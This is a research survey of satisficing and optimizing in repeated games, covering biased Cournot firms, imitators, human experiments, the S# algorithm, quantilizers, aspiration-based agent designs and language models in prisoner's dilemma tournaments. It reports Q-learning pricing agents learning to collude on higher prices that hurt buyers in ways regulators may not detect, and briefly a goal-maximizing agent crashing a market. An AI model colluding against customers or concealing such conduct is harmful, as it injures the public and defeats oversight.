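A firm can also gain from not maximizing when its rival maximizes. In *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, Heifetz and Spiegel (2001) study players who misjudge the return to their own actions. In the Cournot market above, the price is 12 minus total output, but suppose firm A thinks it is 15 minus total output. Firm B judges demand correctly, knows about A's bias, and maximizes its profit. The table compares this case with three others.

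| Firms | Outputs (A, B) | Price | Profits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| A overestimates demand by 3, B maximizes | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| Both overestimate demand by 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |
| Both restrict output to the joint maximum | 3, 3 | 6 | 18, 18 |

B knows that A will produce 6, so its best reply is to cut its own output from 4 to 3. B then earns 9, instead of the 8 it would earn by staying at 4. The cut also raises the price, so A earns 18, up from 16 before it raised its output to 6. If B had kept producing 4, A's profit would have fallen to 12. A gains because it is committed to producing 6. A firm known to maximize its profit could not credibly threaten to do this, because B would expect it to return to 4.

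A bias can also be too large to help. In this market, a firm that overestimates demand by 6 earns 16, the same as it would with no bias, and with a larger bias it earns less.

Heifetz and Spiegel show that if more successful types spread, the population converges to a single moderate bias, 2.4 in this market. An unbiased firm cannot invade because it would earn only 10.24 against a biased rival, less than the 11.52 that biased firms earn against each other. Selection therefore removes the maximizers, even though each firm ends up earning less than the 16 it would earn if both maximized. In Dixon's economy, by contrast, profits in the same market rise to 18 per firm.

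### Why selection rarely favours exact maximization

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove that this also holds outside Cournot markets. In almost every game of the type they consider, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some degree of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. So if rules with higher payoffs spread, the population does not converge to payoff maximization.

The reason is that a small departure from the best action costs little. Suppose firm A overestimates demand by 0.3. It produces 4.2 instead of 4, which would lower its profit by 0.04 if B did not react. But B cuts its output by 0.1, which raises A's profit by 0.42. As the bias shrinks, the direct loss shrinks much faster than the gain from B's reaction, so a small enough bias in the right direction always raises profit.

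Which bias helps depends on the game. In this market, a larger output hurts the rival and leads it to produce less, so overestimating demand is an advantage. Heifetz and Spiegel find that underestimating the return to one's actions spreads in games where aggressive play provokes a harmful reaction. Neither bias has an advantage if players do not affect each other, if each has a dominant action, or if the market is large and competitive, so that no single firm can influence the others. Friedman's conclusion is therefore most likely to hold in markets where firms cannot affect each other's decisions.

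The theorem covers games in which players can vary their actions continuously, such as by producing slightly more. It does not directly cover the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two actions. It also does not apply to infinitely repeated games as a whole, because they have so many equilibria that a small bias could lead to any of several outcomes. The theorem shows that maximization has no general evolutionary advantage, but not that satisficing has one.

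### When rivals cannot see the bias

Firm A gains from its bias only because B reacts to it. If B cannot observe A's bias and assumes that A maximizes profit, B produces 4. A's best output, given its mistaken view of demand, is then 5.5. The price falls to 2.5 and A earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would earn without the bias.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) examines this objection in a general model of two-player games. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, so mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not stable. (Two biased Cournot firms end up at an inefficient outcome because the Cournot model allows only one kind of bias.) When players cannot observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

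Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel reply that observation need not be perfect. They give each firm in the Cournot market a noisy signal of the other's bias, with bounded error, and show that unbiased firms still do not take over. In *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (2005), they also analyse cases in which players observe preferences in only some matches, or can signal them at a cost. Visible preferences may matter even before play begins, because they can influence who plays with whom. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that models of evolving preferences are incomplete without this effect.

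In a repeated game, B may not need to know anything about A's preferences. Suppose each firm chooses its best reply to the other's last output. A earns 13.75 in the first round. B sees that A produced 5.5 and cuts its output to 3.25, which raises A's profit to about 17.9 in the second round. A's profit then stays above 16 and approaches 18. Heifetz and colleagues note that this kind of adjustment leads to the same equilibrium as full knowledge in games where players do not overreact to each other. The objection is therefore strongest when partners keep changing, because B then has no time to learn what A does.

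### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

Imitators can also outperform optimizers. Schipper (2009), in *Imitators and optimizers in Cournot oligopoly*, studied markets containing both types. Imitators copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, while optimizers play a myopic best response to the other firms' last outputs. All firms occasionally make mistakes.

In one example of how imitators get ahead, two imitators and one optimizer sell at a price of 14 minus their total output, and producing q units costs a firm q²/2.

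| Stage | Imitator 1 | Imitator 2 | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium: output | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Profit | 11.76 | 11.76 | 11.76 |
| Imitator 1 produces 4 by mistake: output | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Profit | 9.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| The others adjust: output | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Profit | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The mistake lowers the first imitator's profit, but it lowers the other firms' profits more. The second imitator therefore copies the first, and the optimizer cuts its output to 2, its best reply. If the optimizer also produced 4, every firm's profit would fall to zero. Further mistakes keep changing the firms' outputs, but Schipper proves that imitators earn strictly more than optimizers in the long run, provided that the market can settle at an outcome like the one where the imitators produce 4 and the optimizer produces 2.

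Schipper concludes in the 2005 version of the paper that Friedman's conjecture is false for Cournot markets. He adds that the result seems to hold for more sophisticated optimizers, but would probably fail if imitators remembered that they used to earn more. The result also depends on comparing firms within one market. In the example, the imitators beat the optimizer by 8 to 6, but three optimizers in their own market would earn 11.76 each. If investors could move money between markets, the imitators would look like a poor investment.

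Imitators are also hard to exploit in many two-player games. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) analyzes an imitator facing an opponent that knows its rule and tries to build the largest possible lead. In any symmetric game with two actions per player, the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 5 points, because the imitator copies the first defection and then defects forever. By comparison, a constant defector could get about 400 points ahead of the satisficer with a persistence of 0.99. An opponent can exploit an imitator without limit only if the game contains a cycle like that in rock, paper, scissors, where some other action beats whatever the imitator has just copied.

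An imitator is not a satisficer, because it judges its profit by what its rivals earn. When the imitators' profits fall from 11.76 to 8, they see no more profitable firm to copy, so they keep producing 4. A satisficer with an aspiration of 10 would try another output, even if every rival earned less. An imitator also needs to see what other firms produce and earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one of two imitators defects by mistake, both end up defecting until further mistakes occur, because a lone cooperator always earns less than its partner and so its partner doesn't copy it. Two satisficers can return to cooperation. Schipper's result is therefore evidence against the market selection argument, but it does not support satisficing.

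### What a satisficer can commit to

A satisficer can use the commitment effect in some games without having a bias. Suppose it plays the two-firm Cournot market against a myopic best responder. If it keeps producing x, its rival settles on (12 − x)/2, and the satisficer earns x(12 − x)/2, which is 16 at an output of 4, 17.5 at 5 and 18 at 6. A satisficer that aspires to 17 can therefore stay satisfied only with an output between about 4.6 and 7.4. If it settles in this range, it earns more than the 16 that two maximizers would each earn, and its rival earns less.

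But the satisficer must give its rival time to react. When it first raises its output from 4 to 6, the rival is still producing 4, so the satisficer earns only 12 and may give up too soon. A satisficer that judges an action by its average payoff over several rounds, as in Crandall's later designs, would avoid this.

The effect can also work against a satisficer. If its rival always produces 6, the most it can earn is 9, so its aspiration falls until it accepts 9 and produces 3. Satisficers had the same weakness in the battle of the sexes. A high aspiration therefore works as a commitment only if the rival gives way before the aspiration falls.

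*Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) describes a commitment that comes closer to satisficing. Two players face one of two similar games with equal probability. In both games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A lone defector gets 9.5 in the first game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and 8.5 in the second, which is a stag hunt. Players who maximize in each game separately defect in the first, so they average at most 5. Players who ignore the difference between the games expect to get 9 by defecting against a cooperator, the same as by cooperating, so they can cooperate in both games and get 9. The advantage disappears unless each player can see that the other ignores the difference.

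In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a satisficer gains nothing from commitment against a myopic best responder, which always defects. An optimizer will cooperate there only if it understands the satisficer's rule. In the Cournot market, the satisficer can gain from commitment as long as its opponent reacts to its output.

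## What experiments with people show

Managers may not follow any of the rules in these models, so economists and computer scientists have had people play repeated games, against each other or against programs, and recorded what they did.

### Whether people learn from aspirations

In *Learning to collude*, Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006) tested Dixon's prediction that firms aspiring to the average profit end up colluding. They ran ten sessions with nine or ten students each. On each of up to 81 "days", every student chose one of six rules for responding to a rival's output, and that rule was then matched against everyone else's. For example, one rule always produced the Nash output, and another copied the rival. At the end of each day, the students learned their own profit and the average profit. In four sessions, they could also pay to see another student's rule and profit.

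A student would earn 576 a day in the Nash equilibrium and 648 under full collusion. In eight sessions, profits averaged at least 600 a day over the last ten days. The students did not have fixed partners, but they chose rules rather than outputs, so a student whose rule copied the rival could respond to high output within the same match.

The evidence that aspirations caused this is weaker. For each of 17 students in two sessions, Dixon and colleagues counted the days on which profit had risen but was still below average, when an aspiration learner should switch, and the days on which profit had fallen but was still above average, when a student who looks only at their own trend should switch. They divided each count by the number of times the student changed rules. The first ratio was larger for 11 students by their count, and for 12 by the figures in their tables. But the counts include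 days on which the student did not switch, so a student who was often below average could get a high first ratio without reacting to the average. The first ratio was also larger for more of the students in the session that ended near the Nash profit (7 of 8) than in the one that ended in collusion (5 of 9).

Other explanations also fit the overall results. A simulation in which profitable rules simply spread matched the final mix of rules in nine of the ten sessions. Dixon and colleagues point out that imitation or simple reinforcement could cause this spread.

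### Learning to collude over 1,200 rounds

Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), in *From imitation to collusion*, studied much longer games. Their players did not know how profit depended on output, but they saw every firm's output and profit after each round. Each round took four seconds, so a session could include 1,200 rounds. In games with two firms, each firm earned 40 if both produced the Nash output of 3, 10 if both produced the maximum of 6, and 69 if both produced the minimum of 0.1.

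Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 rounds, as in earlier experiments of that length. After about 100 rounds it began to fall. It fell past the Nash level without levelling off and became almost fully collusive in markets with two firms. In markets with three firms, output also ended well below the Nash level on average.

Friedman and colleagues estimate that players began by imitating the most profitable firm and later combined two other habits. They matched the other firms' output, and they kept changing their own output in the same direction while profit rose, reversing when it fell. Suppose two firms each produce 0.1 and one raises its output to 1. Its profit rises from 69 to 109, and its rival's falls to 20. Once the rival matches it, both earn 60. The first firm's profit has now fallen, so it has a reason to reduce its output.

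Reversing after a fall in profit resembles satisficing with a persistence of 0, because the aspiration level is then the last payoff. Matching is unrelated to satisficing, since a player who matches ignores their own profit. The players did not behave like myopic best responders either. They never learned their best replies, although their play near the end of the game showed that they knew defecting could be profitable.

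The result may not extend to larger markets. In a 2016 replication, Oechssler and colleagues found the same pattern with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. FORRT's *From imitation to collusion*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists the replication as mixed.

### People against learning programs

In *Rage Against the Machines* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010), Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had 681 people play a two-firm Cournot market against one of five programs. Fifty played in a laboratory and the rest on the internet. They knew they faced a program but not how it worked. Each game lasted 40 rounds. The price was 109 minus total output and each unit cost 1 to produce, so in the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296 per round.

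The table shows average outputs in the main internet version.

| Program | People's output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play (best response to all past outputs) | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation of the more profitable firm | 46.4 | 48.4 |

People exploited every program except the imitator, mostly by producing a lot until the program cut back. One person did better against the best-response program by repeating a cycle of four outputs. The next table leaves out the program's small random errors.

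| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person flooded the market in one round, which drove the program out in the next, and then profited for three rounds while the program came back. This cycle earns 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 for the best constant output and 1,522 for the best possible cycle. The person accepts a loss to change what the program does next, much as an opponent does when pumping a satisficer.

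The trial-and-error program came closest to satisficing. Apart from random errors, it kept changing its output in the same direction while profit rose and reversed direction when it didn't. Two copies of this program would approach the collusive output, but people rarely tried to collude with it. About 14 percent of first-time players and 25 percent of repeat players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round against it.

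The more profit an output had earned, the more often the reinforcement learner chose it. Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against this program, largely through luck. In the highest-scoring game, it got stuck at around 10 units and its opponent averaged 2,117.

The imitation program earned slightly more than its human opponents, as the theory of unbeatable imitation suggests. But it did so by keeping output high, which lowered both sides' earnings. People earned less than half as much against it as against the best-response, fictitious-play or trial-and-error programs.

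People were more aggressive against the programs than they are with each other. They produced 33 percent more than the Nash output against the programs, or 17 percent more in the laboratory, compared with about 9 percent less in a similar experiment without programs.

### How people respond to extortion

In their 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Two of the programs were extortioners, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning the program fell further short of the payoff for mutual cooperation than the student did.

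Extortioners earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortioners on average. The stronger extortioner earned €0.192 per round and its opponents about €0.13, while the more generous program earned €0.237 and its opponents about €0.28. The milder extortioner earned €0.208 and the milder generous program €0.235.

Students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever of the four programs they faced. Yet they cooperated in only 34 percent of rounds with extortioners, compared with 68 percent of rounds with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this lack of cooperation as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner lost about €0.011 per round and reduced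 the program's earnings by €0.029.

The students probably had enough time to learn that cooperation was to their advantage. Their cooperation with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives, rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. More than half of the students also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

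Satisficing could produce part of the same gap without any resentment. Suppose a satisficer's aspiration lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and it chooses at random after any payoff below that aspiration. Given the programs' published probabilities, it would cooperate in about 60 percent of rounds with the stronger extortioner. With the more generous program, which never abandons mutual cooperation, it would settle into cooperation within a few rounds. The students cooperated much less than this with both kinds of program, so this rule does not fully explain their behaviour.

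The students' reactions to the previous round support the same conclusion. They cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected, a pattern psychologists and economists call conditional cooperation. The same satisficer, facing the stronger extortioner, would cooperate about 76 percent of the time after cooperation and 50 percent after defection, so it also looks like a conditional cooperator, though a more forgiving one. Percentages that combine all rounds cannot distinguish the two. A clearer test is what players do after defecting against a cooperator, because a satisficer is happy with the result and defects again, while a conditional cooperator cooperates in return.

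Learning optimizers can also cooperate conditionally if they choose among whole strategies. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* models people as players who count how often earlier opponents used each strategy and favour the one with the highest expected payoff. The strategies differ mainly in when they start to defect. Conditional cooperation is therefore poor evidence that people satisfice.

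Whether people can extort each other depends on the incentives and on who has power. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who extorted their partners earned less than generous players unless a €10 bonus made up the difference. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a partner. The 13 of these players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents while their partners earned 16.1 cents, and the 16 who did not extort averaged 22.1 cents.

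### A program that satisfices over strategies

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with both programs and people. They first compared 25 algorithms in two-player games where each player had two actions. The games covered all 144 structures that arise when each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers scored the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival under replicator dynamics.

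S++, which uses an aspiration level to choose among whole strategies, came first or second on every measure at every length, and always first under replicator dynamics. Several entrants chose from similar sets of strategies in different ways, so comparing them shows how much the method of choosing matters. The table gives their average ranks, where 1 is best and 25 is worst.

| Method of choosing | Full set of strategies | Simpler set |
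|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level, after removing strategies that look too poor (S++) | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Aspiration level only (S) | 6.4 | not tested |
| Best record so far, with some exploration (EEE) | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Regret minimization (Exp3) | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Satisficing thus did better than two common forms of optimizing over the same options, though S++ mixes satisficing with optimizing. Pavlov, which behaves like a satisficer with a fixed aspiration in the prisoner's dilemma, did poorly. Its average rank was 17.6, and it came near the bottom in the longest matches.

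*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of S++ with 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each person played four games of 50 to 57 rounds against different partners, without knowing which were human, and earned between $5 and $15. Against people, S++ earned about as much as other people did, and against another copy of itself it earned more than people did. But S++ and a person reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, and pairs of people often failed to cooperate too.

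Crandall and colleagues then built S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a version of S++ with a set of messages to send before each round, such as proposals, threats and praise. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. S# also takes its partner's proposals into account when choosing a strategy, though it gives less weight to proposals from partners who break their word.

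In the final study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a game that rewards taking turns, either against each other or against the algorithm S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated often. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair when players could send messages. Two copies of S# did about as well without messages as people did with them, and far better with messages. S# threatened more and praised less than people did, but people judged it to be human about as often as they judged real people to be.

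Crandall and colleagues attribute much of the difference between pairs of S# and pairs of people to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke promises. S# usually did neither. Satisficing thus helped it keep cooperating instead of making short-sighted attempts to gain more.

S#'s success may also depend on people not knowing that it is a program. When people played S#, the interface hid each partner's identity. Duersch and colleagues, by contrast, told their subjects that they were playing against a program, and those subjects played aggressively.

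### Short sessions, small stakes and resentment

Most of these games lasted 40 to 60 rounds. In the earlier example with a persistence of 0.99, a satisficer needs about 160 rounds to stop cooperating with a defector. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider about 100 rounds the most that people can reasonably play, but two basic satisficers in their simulations were still earning what random play would yield well past round 100. These experiments therefore don't show how the basic rule would do against people in a long relationship. Friedman and colleagues' players were still competing fiercely after 50 rounds and began to collude only later, so a short session can mislead about the long-run outcome. Artificial agents can play thousands of rounds in the time a person needs for a few.

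The stakes were small enough for people to act on a sense of fairness or a wish to win. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the stronger extortioner lost about €0.66 over 60 rounds. In Duersch and colleagues' laboratory, people paid in proportion to their profits produced about 42 units on average, compared with about 48 for people paid a fixed €10. If payments of this size change behaviour, the results are a poor guide to how agents that manage large sums would behave.

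Resentment matters most for predictions about extortion. An artificial agent that only maximizes its payoff might give in completely, as Press and Dyson's simulated learner did, so extortion could yield higher payoffs against such agents than it did against students.

The experiments with people also lacked the selection that the evolutionary models assume. Students who earned little stayed in the game until the end, whereas in the models, copies of more successful players replace low earners.

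## Satisficing and optimizing AI agents in repeated games

Developers can choose an AI agent's decision rule, whereas people bring their own habits to an experiment. Some AI safety researchers want developers to build agents that do not maximize, though their reasons have little to do with cooperation or survival. Economists have come closer to this topic by asking which learning rules firms would choose for software that competes on their behalf. More recently, researchers have had language models play repeated games.

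### Why some researchers want agents that do not maximize

An agent that maximizes a flawed goal may pursue it in ways nobody intended. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market and that might cause a crash in the process.

Jessica Taylor proposed a safer kind of agent, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things people usually do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction, for example the top tenth. With the top tenth, no action can be more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one action in a thousand in the base distribution would crash the market, the quantilizer crashes it at most 1 percent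 of the time, even if that is the most profitable plan, whereas a maximizer would then do it every time. Choosing from a smaller fraction serves the stated goal better but gives less protection.

Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues abandon the assumption that more is better. In their project, SatisfIA, an agent's goal is to keep certain quantities within acceptable ranges, for example to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without a fall in GDP. They call these ranges aspirations and distinguish their approach from satisficing. A satisficer, as they define it, still tries to increase a quantity but stops at some point, so it may exploit flaws in how that quantity measures what people want. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* adds that it may be impossible to write down any function that would be safe to maximize.

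In the simplest version, which *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* describes, the agent has to make the expected total of one quantity equal a target. It decides roughly as follows:

1. For each action, work out the lowest and highest expected totals that would still be possible afterwards.
2. Pick one action freely, for example because it looks safe.
3. If that action cannot meet the target, pair it with an action that misses on the other side, and choose between them at random so that the average is right.
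4. Take the chosen action, set a new target for the situation that results, and start again.

Suppose the target is 6. Action X allows expected totals between 0 and 4, and action Y between 8 and 10. The agent picks each with probability 1/2, then aims for 4 if it took X and 8 if it took Y.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the rule to several quantities at once. They prove that the agent fulfils its aspiration whenever this is possible, provided it knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. Their agent acts alone. There appears to be no published test of quantilizers or aspiration-based agents against optimizing opponents. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) continues Heitzig's research with a different kind of goal, and it still lists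 tests in large environments with many agents as crucially needed.

### What carries over to games with a rival

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents limit how far they push an outcome in a task. Satisficers in repeated games judge the payoffs they get from playing a rival, and they cooperate because of how the two players' aspirations affect each other. The theorems about these satisficers therefore do not apply to quantilizers and aspiration-based agents, but simple examples suggest how those agents might behave.

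How often a quantilizer cooperates depends on what it ranks. Suppose its base distribution copies people who cooperate in 60 percent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and it picks from the top half. If it ranks actions by their payoff in the current round, defection ranks first. The top half then contains all 40 percentage points of defection and only 10 of cooperation, so the quantilizer defects 80 percent of the time, much like a myopic best responder. If it instead ranked whole strategies by what they earn in a long match against tit-for-tat, the cooperative ones would rank first.

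An opponent cannot pump a quantilizer, because a quantilizer has no aspiration level that rises with good payoffs. But its randomness can lower its payoff. In the first pumping game, B guarantees 2 and A can lose 9. If the base distribution contains A and B equally and the quantilizer samples from the best three quarters of that distribution, it plays A a third of the time, even when it correctly predicts that the opponent will punish A. It then averages −1.67 and does not improve over time.

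An aspiration-based agent would be safer in the prisoner's dilemma, at least if it could predict its partner. Suppose its target is an average of 3 per round. Against a constant defector it can get at most 1, so it would have to lower its target to 1 and defect, but it would not lose 80 points to trial and error. Against a constant cooperator it can get anything from 3 to 5, and it would meet its target by cooperating, whereas a maximizer would defect and earn 5. The designers want this restraint, but in a population with many unconditional cooperators, maximizers would earn more and spread. Predicting the partner is also difficult. Dima and colleagues assume fixed, known probabilities, which the agent would not have if its partner were also learning, unless it could model how the partner learns.

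### When makers choose their agents' learning rules

Suppose two firms each deploy a learning agent and can adjust how it decides. The agents then play one game, and their makers play another, in which each tries to find the setting that earns the most. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, a paper since retitled *Learned Collusion*, analyses this second game. Each maker can give its Q-learner a bias b towards cooperation, so that it cooperates whenever

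value of cooperating + b > value of defecting.

After each round, the learner updates the value of the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × [(1 − δ) × payoff + δ × highest current value],

where α is the speed of learning and δ the weight on the future. Compte's main example sets α to 0.5 and δ to 0.95. For the action with the highest value, the formula then reduces to 0.975 × old value + 0.025 × payoff, which is how a satisficer with a persistence of 0.975 updates its aspiration.

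The game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for a lone defector and −0.5 for a lone cooperator. Each learner picks an action at random in a tenth of rounds. Compte simulated 90 matches of 10,000 rounds for each pair of biases, with both learners initially inclined to defect.

| Biases (A, B) | A's payoff | B's payoff | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
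|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04, 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04, 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06, 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08, 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

If neither agent has a bias, either maker gains by adding one. A bias of 0.04 raises that maker's payoff from 1.16 to 1.45, though the rival gains more. Once both agents have a bias of 0.04, neither maker gains by changing it, so this is an equilibrium. Removing the bias, for example, would cut a maker's payoff from 1.74 to 1.56. It is also an equilibrium for both to use 0.06.

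### Why a small bias sustains cooperation

Unbiased Q-learners can get stuck in mutual defection. A learner that tries cooperation alone gets −0.5, and after many such failures the calculated value of cooperating is 0.925, against 1 for defecting. About once in 400 rounds, both learners try cooperation at the same time, which raises its value to 0.9875. That is still below 1, so an unbiased learner goes back to defecting. A bias of 0.04 toward cooperation raises the value to 1.0275, so the learner cooperates again. If both learners have this bias, one round of mutual cooperation can be enough to restart cooperation.

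The same arithmetic explains why a bias of 0.08 is too large. Even if cooperation always fails, it scores 0.925 + 0.08 = 1.005, so the learner keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. In Compte's simulations, an unbiased opponent exploited such a learner in half of all rounds. Any bias below 0.075 avoids this. The makers therefore do best with an agent that quickly resumes cooperation but still stops cooperating with a partner that always defects.

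Biases also help while the players are cooperating. Compte found that cooperation between unbiased learners regularly breaks down into disorganized phases, in which the learners value both actions about equally and keep switching between them. If such a phase lasts too long, both values fall and the learners return to mutual defection. A bias shortens these phases. It acts as a commitment, like that of a firm known to overestimate demand, but the rival does not need to know about the bias because its own learner responds to the payoffs.

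Satisficers have an advantage over unbiased Q-learners in getting from mutual defection back to cooperation. When only one player switches from defecting to cooperating, the other receives a windfall. In Karandikar and colleagues' model, this windfall helps satisficers return to cooperation. Compte points out that the same windfall raises a Q-learner's value of defecting, which makes cooperation harder to reach.

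Makers do not always have a reason to add a bias. When Compte cut the speed of learning to 0.1, having no bias also became an equilibrium, in which both agents defected almost all the time and earned about 1. When he reduced the loss from cooperating alone and made the matches longer, having no bias was the only equilibrium, but the agents already earned 1.83 without one. Random payoffs, which can unsettle satisficers, made biases more useful. With independent random shocks to each player's payoff, unbiased learners earned about 1.12, while pairs at the equilibrium biases earned between 1.56 and 1.88.

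These are equilibria only among Q-learners with different biases, and a maker might do better with another kind of agent. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (2024) examines a player that knows its opponents are Q-learners and plans against them. This player can manipulate them, which helps or harms them depending on how closely their interests match its own. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies owners who choose what to tell their own regret-minimizing agents about the payoffs. In one game with opposed interests, an owner can gain from a false report only if it first changes how the other player's agent behaves.

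### Pricing algorithms and their customers

In a market, cooperation between sellers means higher prices. Compte applied his method to two firms that each have a cost of 1 per unit and choose one of seven prices from 1.4 to 2.0. In the Nash equilibrium, each charges 1.4 and earns 1.97. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged 1.9, which would earn them 3.53 each.

Unbiased Q-learners charged 1.4 about 60 percent of the time and earned about 2.25 on average. Compte then let each firm bias its agent towards prices that would be profitable if the other firm charged the same. In equilibrium both firms added a bias and earned about 3. Late in these matches, the most common outcome was that both charged 1.8. Buyers then pay 0.8 above cost, twice the margin in the Nash equilibrium. An outcome that is efficient for the two firms can therefore be bad for their buyers, and the same is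 true of the collusion between satisficing firms in Dixon's model.

Compte started from simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which Q-learning algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to. Those algorithms could base their prices on past prices, whereas Compte's agents react only to their own profits. He warns that this kind of collusion is harder to regulate, because the firms do not have to communicate or even observe each other, and an outsider may not be able to detect the bias.

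Later work that Compte cites found competitive prices more likely when algorithms also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. This fits Dridi and Lehmann's finding that learners who take account of untried actions always end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. In pricing, updating this way leaves firms worse off but benefits their customers. All these results come from simulations published between 2020 and 2023, with simple learners and stylized markets, so they are weak evidence about the pricing software that firms use in 2026.

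### Language models in short games

Developers do not program language models with a decision rule for repeated games, so researchers have to infer one from how the models play. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many kinds of two-player games for 10 rounds each. When GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection.

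A satisficer would make the same seemingly unforgiving choice, because defecting against a cooperator earns it the highest payoff. An optimizer would also defect, because the other player was going to keep cooperating regardless. GPT-4's play was more informative when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It then returned to cooperation in the third round. The basic satisficing rule reacts only to payoffs, so that message would not have changed a basic satisficer's play.

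GPT-4 also did badly in the battle of the sexes, where it failed to coordinate with a program that alternated between the two options. Basic satisficers cannot learn to alternate either. But GPT-4 improved when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which suggests that it could recognize the pattern but did not act on it unprompted.

### Language models in an evolving population

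Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into populations of 24 agents that played the standard prisoner's dilemma. In most tournaments, ten classic strategies and two language models each started with two copies. After each phase, strategies with higher scores gained members. One entrant, Pavlov, is in effect a satisficer with a fixed aspiration. Another, a Bayesian program, is close to a modelling optimizer because it works out which of four strategies its opponent is probably using and plays the best response.

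The next table shows how many members each had at the end. All started with two.

| Models | Chance that a match ends after each round | Pavlov | Bayesian program | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Pavlov came first in one tournament, where matches averaged about nine rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this partly to the older Gemini model, which cooperated relatively little. When the newer Gemini model replaced the older one, Pavlov stopped growing and the Bayesian program took the lead. In the last tournament, most matches ended after a single round, so strategies usually had no chance to respond to a defection. Gemini defected almost every time and eliminated nearly every other strategy, including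 Pavlov. OpenAI's model cooperated in 96 percent of rounds and died out.

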